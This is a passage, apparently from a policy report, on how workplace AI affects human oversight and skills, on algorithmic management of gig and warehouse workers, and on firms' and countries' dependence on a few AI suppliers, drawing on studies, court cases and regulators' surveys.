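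People can stay in control without reading everything agents write, just as managers don't read everything their staff write, and automatic tests catch many software errors. But waiting for people is now the main delay. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spend 80% of the time in a session waiting for human input, so each approval that employees remove makes the agents more productive. Some employees have agents sort other agents' requests or review their output. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them more than almost any other company, so its experience is probably a better guide to what is possible than to what is typical.

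Visible mistakes can slow this process. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors often chose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. The problem is most serious when errors are rare or hard to see. Airport security partly addresses this with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Screeners then have something to find, and supervisors can measure how often they find it. A company could plant errors among its AI's decisions in the same way, or have staff decide a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer.

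### The hardest part of the job

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation often leaves people with the hardest work. Her examples came from chemical plants, steelworks and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they understand well enough to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly has to watch the system and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching because their attention wanders after about half an hour if little happens. Taking over is difficult because the operator must diagnose an unusual fault under pressure, with skills that have weakened from lack of use.

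Bainbridge argued that if a company uses a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, a person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly. She also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but the next generation would not have. Automation may therefore seem safer in its early years than it is. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

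The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed this pattern. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They put the plane into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

### Losing skills and never learning them

Deskilling happens when a person or an organisation loses an ability because a machine now exercises it. The best-known recent evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the live video, and doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń,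 Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), compares examinations done without AI before and after the change. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational. The researchers compared records from before and after the change, rather than assigning some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. For example, the centres did 74% more colonoscopies in the later period than before (1,382, including 734 with AI), and rushed doctors may find less.

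The drop is also harder to interpret because doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. In randomised trials, this kind of AI has usually raised detection. When Cesare Hassan and colleagues (2023) combined 21 such trials, the rate was 44% with AI and 36% without. Either the Polish doctors' skills declined by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, in which case part of the six-point drop was not caused by a loss of skill. The study makes deskilling plausible, even among experts and within months, but doesn't establish how much skill the doctors lost.

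The evidence that AI can stop people from learning skills in the first place is stronger, because it comes from a randomised trial. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working at Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant, then tested everyone without AI. Those with the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would most need to supervise AI. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

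Programmers' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain ideas typically scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But they chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have asked better questions. The trial also tested people straight after a single session, so it cannot show whether the gap would last through months of practice, or whether they would ever need the missing knowledge.

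Users report the opposite of deskilling. In the survey of about 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's June report, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as those who delegated least. This is weak evidence, as Anthropic acknowledges, because people are poor judges of skills they have stopped using. Accountants at one firm did not notice they had lost skills until the firm gave up its bookkeeping software.

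An organisation can also lose a skill when experts leave and nobody replaces them. At Anthropic, juniors' share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Hiring managers there now give more weight to judgement and autonomy. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to start as juniors, so an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors.

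Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring. Two thirds of the companies had cut hiring because of AI, while only two had eliminated jobs and dismissed the people in them, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study. The companies are all customers of an AI supplier, so they do not represent business as a whole.

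Individual companies have little reason to solve this problem. Training juniors is expensive, AI now does the simple work that used to pay for it, and rivals can hire juniors away once they are skilled. Some try anyway. Huxiu describes law firms where AI writes first drafts and junior lawyers review them with senior ones, so that the juniors still develop judgement. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewing drafts teaches as much as writing them, but the programmers' results suggest it could if the juniors have to explain what is wrong and why.

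### What it costs to switch the system off

An invented example shows how the cost of giving up an AI system can grow. An insurer's claims department has 20 people, who each earn $6,000 and handle 200 claims a month. The insurer buys an AI system for $20,000 a month and keeps two people to supervise it. The department's monthly cost falls from $120,000 to $32,000, a saving of $88,000.

Suppose the company loses the system for a month, perhaps because of an outage at the supplier. If this happens in the first year, 12 of the former staff agree to come back for double pay and work at their old speed. By the fifth year, the company has 50% more claims because cheap processing helped it win customers. Its former staff have retired or changed careers, so it hires 20 contractors at $15,000 each. They do not know the company's rules and process only 50 claims each. The two supervisors are out of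 practice and work at half speed. Each delayed claim costs $50 in complaints and penalties.

| | Year one | Year five |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that month | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Handled by the two supervisors | 400 | 200 |
| Handled by temporary staff | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| Left waiting | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Cost of temporary staff | $144,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of delays | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Total cost of the month | $204,000 | $540,000 |

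The month costs more than two and a half times as much in year five, although the system has not changed. The true difference could be larger, because if several insurers used the same system and lost it at the same time, they would compete for the same contractors.

The company could prepare by keeping three more people and having all five handle claims by hand every day. In year five they would process 1,000 claims themselves and could guide the contractors, who might then manage 100 each. The month would cost $450,000, which is $90,000 less. But the three extra salaries come to $216,000 a year, so keeping them saves money only if the company expects to lose the system for more than two months a year, and a careful manager might reasonably decide against it.

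Giving up the system for good would be harder still. The insurer would need 30 people to handle 6,000 claims, and its monthly costs would be $148,000 higher than those of a rival that kept its AI. It would have to recruit 28 of the 30 for a job that few people had learned in the previous five years, and it would have only two out-of-practice supervisors to train them. The managers could still order the switch-off, but they would need a very strong reason. A suspicion that the system was treating some customers unfairly might not be enough, particularly if nobody left in the department could confirm it.

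### Harmless losses and successful reversals

Many adults have forgotten how to do long division without being harmed by the loss. Aimee Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies of calculators in schools and found that they generally did not harm pupils' mathematical skills, and improved them when pupils could also use calculators in tests. A calculator is cheap, almost never wrong and easy to replace, and its user still decides what to calculate. An AI that decides insurance claims may be cheap, but it is wrong more often, is harder to replace and makes decisions that its users would otherwise make.

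A loss of skill can be worth accepting. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, as the randomised trials suggest, patients may be better off with a doctor who has come to depend on it than with one who has never used it. The loss matters when the AI is unavailable, or when it makes a mistake that only a skilled doctor would notice.

Some companies have taken work back from AI. The finance site Switzer recounts that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to cut 45 call-centre jobs in July 2025, saying that its voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The bank reversed the decision and apologised the next month, after the staff's union said that calls were increasing. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service,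 and Klarna began recruiting people again, though it kept the assistant.

These reversals show that competition can also push companies back towards human work. But both were fairly easy, and neither company was in the position of the insurer in year five. Customers notice bad service immediately, new call-centre staff can learn the job in weeks, and plenty of people already know how to do it. The bank also acted so quickly that its staff had hardly left.

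Airlines have relied on automation for decades and still keep pilots who can fly without it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Regulators also require two pilots in an airliner's cockpit and test them regularly in simulators. Because every airline has to pay for this, none can undercut its rivals by letting its pilots' skills decline. Insurers and accounting firms have no comparable rule for the work they give to AI.

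Practice has to cover the right skills, though. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Office work consists almost entirely of mental tasks, so an occasional day of processing claims by hand may not be enough to preserve the skills it requires.

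## Workers whose manager is software

Some companies use software to assign, monitor, pay, rate or dismiss workers, a practice called algorithmic management. Millions of people already work under such systems, most of which are far simpler than the AI agents that offices are now adopting.

### A shift on a delivery app

Apps differ, but a food courier might log in at six and get an offer from dispatch software, showing the restaurant, the distance and a fee. She has a short time to accept. She may refuse, but she doesn't know whether refusing will bring her fewer offers later. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Uber driver who had the same doubt after rejecting two trips: "Is the system trying to ignore me?" Six of seven large US platforms assign jobs and set pay by opaque rules, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

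Once she accepts, the software predicts when she will arrive and measures her against that time. A slow kitchen can make her late. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a study of food delivery platforms, points out that the platforms have data on the whole system but show couriers little of it, leaving them to deal with the resulting problems themselves.

The customer then rates her. A run of low ratings, or a pattern that looks like fraud, can trigger a warning, a suspension or "deactivation", the industry's word for closing a worker's account. Often she doesn't deal with a person until she appeals. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). An appeal can restore the account, but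 she earns nothing from it in the meantime.

In a warehouse, a handheld scanner shows a picker which item to fetch next and records the time of every scan. A long gap between scans counts as time off task. Colin Lecher's *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (The Verge, 2019) described company documents showing that Amazon's system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. In roughly a year, one Baltimore warehouse dismissed about 300 people for low productivity. Amazon said supervisors could override the system.

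### How common it is

The best international figures come from Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), who work for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Their survey reached 6,047 mid-level managers by telephone in 2024, at firms with 20 or more employees in six countries. They asked about 15 kinds of software that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The table gives the percentage of managers whose firms had at least one tool of each type:

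| | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures overstate how many people have software as their manager. A shop that uses a program to write its rota counts as an adopter, even if the manager rewrites the rota every week. Only 14% of managers across the six countries said their firms had software that penalises poor performance, according to the OECD.

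Surveys of workers give lower numbers, since a firm can own a tool without applying it to everyone. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of workers in all 27 EU countries that the European Commission's research centre ran in 2024 and 2025. About 24% of workers said that software allocates their working time, and 12% said that their employer monitors their calls or emails, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. Control is much tighter for people who do professional work remotely through online platforms. Three quarters of those in another European survey reported constant time tracking, and half reported surveillance of their screens (WageIndicator, *Algorithmic control shapes platform work*, 2026).

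### What happened when Uber changed its pay formula

Until 2023, Uber drivers in Britain received a fixed share of each fare, most recently 75%, and the fare depended on distance and time. Uber then introduced "dynamic pricing", which calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip. The calculation uses location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. To find out what changed, Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group for gig workers. They obtained data on 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 from 258 drivers who had used their legal right to a copy of their records.

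Drivers earned an average of £22.20 for each hour they were logged in and available in the year before the change and £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, and on that basis hourly pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. These figures imply that drivers were earning during about 60% of their available time before the change and 53% after it, so most of the loss came from longer unpaid waiting. Uber pays nothing for waiting time, so it has little reason to limit the number of drivers on the road.

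Uber maintained that its average cut had not changed, while drivers believed it was taking more. Both can be right. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found this pattern. The mean cut stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and Uber took a larger share of the more expensive trips.

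Drivers' experience also became less useful for predicting their pay for a time. A statistical model based on trips in 2021 explained 84% of the variation in trip pay in 2022, but a model based on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay worse than guessing the average. By 2024 the previous year's trips were a good guide again, so drivers could presumably relearn how the system paid, at least until Uber changed it again.

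The study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in earnings. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and people who seek help from a campaign group may have had worse experiences than most. Among the 114 drivers who worked throughout, 93 earned less per hour after dynamic pricing began and 21 earned more. This comparison is more informative than the overall average because newcomers cannot affect it.

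American evidence is weaker. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School calculated that Uber's cut had risen above 50% in some US cities in 2026, but his data came from only three drivers, who had made about 50,000 trips (Business Insider, *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income*, 2026). Uber puts its average cut at about 21%, partly because it subtracts insurance before calculating its share. Drivers' gross pay per working hour rose 7.3% in the year to mid-2026, to $24.41, according to Gridwise, a company that sells data on the industry. A larger cut therefore need not mean lower pay if fares rise enough.

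The courts have yet to decide whether the software also learns the lowest pay that each driver will accept. In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange filed a claim in Amsterdam relating to about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, alleging that Uber unlawfully uses profiling to set pay and allocate work. Uber denies adjusting the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour. Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* quotes Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, as saying in 2023 that the company could get better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their behaviour. He was talking about which trips drivers see, so the remark does not contradict the denial, but choosing who sees the well-paid trips would also affect earnings.

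### Injuries, stress and autonomy

Software can make work more dangerous by penalizing caution. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings. The interviews show that this pressure exists, but not how many injuries it causes.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), by Gordon Burtch and colleagues, compares injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Warehouses with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones, probably because robots take over heavy lifting and long walks while the remaining workers repeat the same movements faster. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the robots from that of the software that sets the pace.

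In a 2024 report, *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, the staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders described internal Amazon studies that linked faster work to more injuries. They accused the company of rejecting changes that might have slowed work down. Amazon replied that a second team had checked one of the studies and found no causal link.

The evidence on stress is broader, though the effects are small. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*. Monitored workers reported slightly more stress and slightly less job satisfaction, and they performed no better on average. A survey of Norwegian workers published by the think tank FEPS links algorithmic management to less autonomy, heavier workloads and lower trust. The survey cannot show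 whether the software or the problems came first, since firms may buy such software for jobs that already have these problems. FEPS adds that the harm depends on workplace conditions and is not inevitable.

In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used the software thought it had improved their decisions, but nearly two thirds of the managers had at least one concern about it. Workers can also benefit if the software treats everyone consistently.

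### Who gives the orders

Critics of the phrase "algorithmic boss" argue that the software only carries out an employer's orders. Deliveroo's booking system in Italy fits this description. It gave riders who missed shifts less access to future ones, even if they had been ill or on strike, because someone at the company had decided which absences should count. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system discriminated unlawfully. Uber's managers also chose its new pay formula, for commercial reasons.

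Others argue that the orders no longer come from anyone who can explain or change them. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers using such software said they could not follow its logic, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Uber told a Dutch court that people reviewed its decisions to dismiss drivers. The court found the reviews to be "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Like the doctors at the health insurer Cigna, the reviewers exercised little judgement.

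In the same case, however, Uber argued that trade secrets entitled it to withhold information about how its software reached decisions. This implies that Uber had such information, so drivers were left without an explanation at least partly because Uber declined to give one.

Companies thus control the rules, even when no person decides an individual worker's case. Like many workers before them, these workers depend on a company they cannot direct, and a court or regulator can still order the company to change its software. This would be harder if employers gave an AI system only a goal, such as a lower cost per delivery, and let it work out the rules. A manager could then be responsible for a rule that nobody wrote and that she did not know existed.

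The software has less power over workers who can easily leave. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to rule that all Uber drivers are employees. *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026) explains that the court gave weight to drivers' freedom to use several platforms and earn money elsewhere. A driver with three apps can switch when one pays badly, which is harder for someone who has borrowed to buy a car and gets most of his trips from one company.

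### Rules on automated dismissal and warehouse quotas

The EU's general data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone's life. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million under this law for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, its French counterpart. Uber is appealing. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that people always reviewed permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

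The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets more detailed rules for companies that organise work through apps or websites. They must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and may not process data about their emotional or psychological state. Only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can demand an explanation and a human review, and the platform must respond to a review request within two weeks. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, a requirement meant to prevent symbolic reviews like those in the Amsterdam case. These protections also cover people who are genuinely self-employed. The directive makes it easier for others to claim employee status, because a platform that controls someone's work must prove that the person is not an employee.

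Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. Elsewhere, workers generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until their parliament acts. The European Commission estimates that 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, though many do so only occasionally. The directive does not cover warehouse staff and office workers whose ordinary employers use the same kinds of software.

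Several US states regulate the pace of warehouse work. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing. It bans quotas that prevent people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules, and lets workers see their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. Minnesota's law also requires the state to investigate any warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average, so the state can catch a dangerous pace even if the employer has no written quota.

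That provision matters because employers can dispute what a quota is. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas and assessed workers against their colleagues' performance. The state's labour commissioner said the law was meant to prevent exactly this kind of system. If everyone speeds up to avoid being among the slowest, the standard rises without any manager raising it.

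## Dependence on a few AI suppliers

Most companies that automate work rent their AI. An insurer that automates its claims might buy a program from a small software firm and so depend on four other companies with which it has no contract. The program sends each claim to a model from a company such as Anthropic. The model runs in Amazon's cloud, on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made in Taiwan.

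A chain like this fails more often than any single link. Suppose the data centre, the cloud software, the model service and the insurer's program each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Each is down for about 9 hours a year, but the whole chain is down for about 35. A second model service as a backup would remove only about 9 of those hours.

### How concentrated each link is

The AI supply chain is most concentrated at the chip stage. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of the rest comes from chips that Google and Amazon design. TSMC manufactures nearly all of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

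Amazon, Microsoft and Google took just over 60% of worldwide cloud spending in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. The top three clouds served more than 80% of the financial firms surveyed for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, though that figure counts customers, not spending.

A few companies also dominate the market for models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spend on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. These shares add up to 183%, so many firms already use more than one supplier.

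Thousands of companies sell AI applications, but many of them pass their customers' requests to the same few models. A firm that switches applications may still depend on the same model.

### Outages, new terms and lost access

Users can be hurt even if the AI works as its developer intended, because the data centres it runs on can fail. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world, including Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and several British banks. According to Amazon, two copies of a program were updating the internet addresses of a database. One ran slowly and restored an out-of-date list, which the other then deleted as obsolete, so other programs could no longer find the database. Engineers had to repair the error by hand, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

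In November 2026 a Microsoft outage interrupted Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot worldwide (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the users affected, so one outage can affect even rival AI labs. It attributes the year's major cloud outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, and cites an estimate that a serious outage costs a business an average of $1.85 million an hour.

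A supplier can also change the product. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the decision. Few people still used it, and software companies could keep using it through the API for the time being. If they had lost it too, they would have had to test their products again, because a model that is better on average can still fail in some cases that the old one handled correctly.

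Suppliers can also raise their prices. The invented insurer described earlier paid $20,000 a month for a system that, by its fifth year, saved it $148,000 a month compared with human staff. A supplier without rivals could raise the price to almost $168,000 a month before the insurer would save money by hiring people again. If a rival sold an equally good system for $20,000 a month, and the insurer wanted to recover the $120,000 cost of switching within a year, the supplier could not charge much more than $30,000 a month. By year five, competition between suppliers would therefore protect the insurer far better than the option of going back to human work.

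Governments can interrupt access too. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its models out of military contractors' work, and Anthropic sued.

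The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that even a very powerful customer could not replace it immediately. But the Pentagon had an alternative, because OpenAI agreed to supply it at almost the same time. Agencies and contractors that were not involved in the dispute faced the cost of changing suppliers.

A user may also lose access because of a foreign government's decision. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the company, though India had not. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara sued.

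A supplier sometimes has a good reason to refuse customers. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. British banks had restricted access, which the UK government's AI adviser called a wake-up call, according to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*. Unlike a power company, which normally has a legal duty to serve everyone in its area, an AI company can usually turn customers away.

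### Many firms making the same mistake

Correlated failure means many firms fail at the same time for the same reason. An outage at a shared supplier is the simplest case. A shared model can also cause it while running normally, because every firm that uses the model gets the same errors.

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given creditworthy applicant is about one in ten trillion. If they all use the same model in the same way, the chance is 5%. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator who inspects lenders one at a time would not notice the difference.

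Buying from different suppliers may help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

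In financial markets, similar errors can reinforce each other. If many funds' models rate a bond as too risky at the same moment, the funds sell it together, and the falling price makes it look riskier still. But AI does not always make investors act alike. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with two kinds of AI. Algorithms that learn by trial and error which action pays best coordinated closely, but were prone to something like a bank run, in which everyone withdraws money because others do. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour varied and was hard to predict. A regulator might still prefer the language models, though their unpredictability makes a crisis harder to plan for.

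### What financial regulators have found

The best evidence about dependence on AI suppliers comes from finance, where regulators can ask firms what they use. Two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, surveyed financial firms in 2026 and found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The total number of these systems also grew, so the number from outside suppliers must have risen by more than half.

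Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about their own. In all, 24% reported deep knowledge of outside suppliers' AI, compared with 77% for AI they had built themselves. Eighty-one per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Forty per cent considered their dependence on critical suppliers a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years.

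An earlier survey by the two regulators, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024), found that the three biggest suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, but only 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. At that time, at least, firms were more likely to share a cloud provider than a model provider.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) monitors financial risks that cross borders. FSB (2025) examined the AI supply chain by criticality (how much damage the loss of a supplier would do), concentration (how far firms rely on the same few suppliers) and substitutability (how easily firms could replace a supplier). A supplier is most dangerous when it is critical, widely shared and hard to replace. Many banks can safely share a supplier if they could replace it quickly.

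In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, urged banks and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Bailey's main worry was cyberattacks, because AI makes it faster and cheaper to find flaws in software that many banks share.

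Central banks have since given similar warnings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concluded in November that common technologies and providers were deepening the links between financial firms. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned of heavy reliance on a few suppliers. A paper in the same review found that banks could face shared risks even if they used the same AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, if one bank used a model to detect fraud and another used it to assess borrowers, an outage would stop both tasks.

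These findings show that the exposure is large and growing. It is much harder to judge from them how likely a serious failure is, partly because the banks know so little about the systems they buy.

### Countries that buy their AI abroad

Like the insurer, a whole country can depend on a few AI suppliers. In 2025, Oxford University researchers led by Vili Lehdonvirta found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran most of them. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, has warned that this concentration may limit investment within the euro area, according to Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems*.

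In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, shortly before companies had to comply. Poland and Portugal had little influence over either decision.

National AI programmes can replace some parts of the AI supply chain. A government can pay for applications, collect data in its own language, build data centres and train a model. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, a language model with open weights and published training data, on a public supercomputer in Lugano and released it in September 2025. It was well behind the best commercial models, but no foreign company can withdraw it.

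However, the supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips. Building an alternative to Nvidia and TSMC would take many years and enormous sums, and China, which has spent heavily on this, still makes far fewer advanced chips than it wants. Having a data centre within the country does not always help either, because if an American company owns it, US courts can order the company to hand over data stored there.

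Some countries have bargaining power because they could withhold something the United States needs for AI chips, but most have nothing comparable. Nvidia needs TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and TSMC needs ASML's machines from the Netherlands, so the United States could not cut off everyone without risking its own supply.

According to Wraight, the trade association techUK argues that British finance does not need to "own the tech stack to be sovereign", as long as it keeps control and a choice of suppliers. techUK's members include large American technology companies, which would lose business if Britain built everything itself. The argument is still reasonable for ordinary commercial risks, because a bank with several suppliers can leave one that raises its prices. It is weaker for political risks, because the US government could restrict all the American suppliers at once.

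### Rival labs and models anyone can download

Competition between AI companies is strong for now. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, so customers do switch suppliers. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) also found that the price of using a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell 280-fold in about two years. A firm that always wants the newest model gains less, because the big price drops apply to abilities that are no longer new.

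Open-weight models offer more independence. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model. The developer can stop publishing new versions but cannot switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded.

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, but Western companies have released large ones too. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), and Amazon released Ergo in December. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

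On these figures, a company that lost Opus 5.5 and switched to Ergo could still complete about three quarters as many tasks. That makes Ergo a useful backup, far better than the insurer's two out-of-practice supervisors. It would be less satisfactory as a permanent replacement, because a rival that kept Opus 5.5 would fail fewer than half as often.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That delay hardly matters for routine office work. It matters more in computer security, where an attacker with the newer model could find flaws that the defender's older model missed.

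Running such a model takes expensive equipment and skilled staff. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs about a terabyte of memory, which nearly fills a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars. A large bank can afford several, but a small firm would probably rent one from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It would then depend on a cloud company again, though it could move the model to another.

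Open weights protect users best against a model's withdrawal or a sudden price rise. They do little about the small number of chip suppliers, and they can increase the risk that many systems fail at once if thousands of firms download the same model.

### Rules for suppliers and public computers

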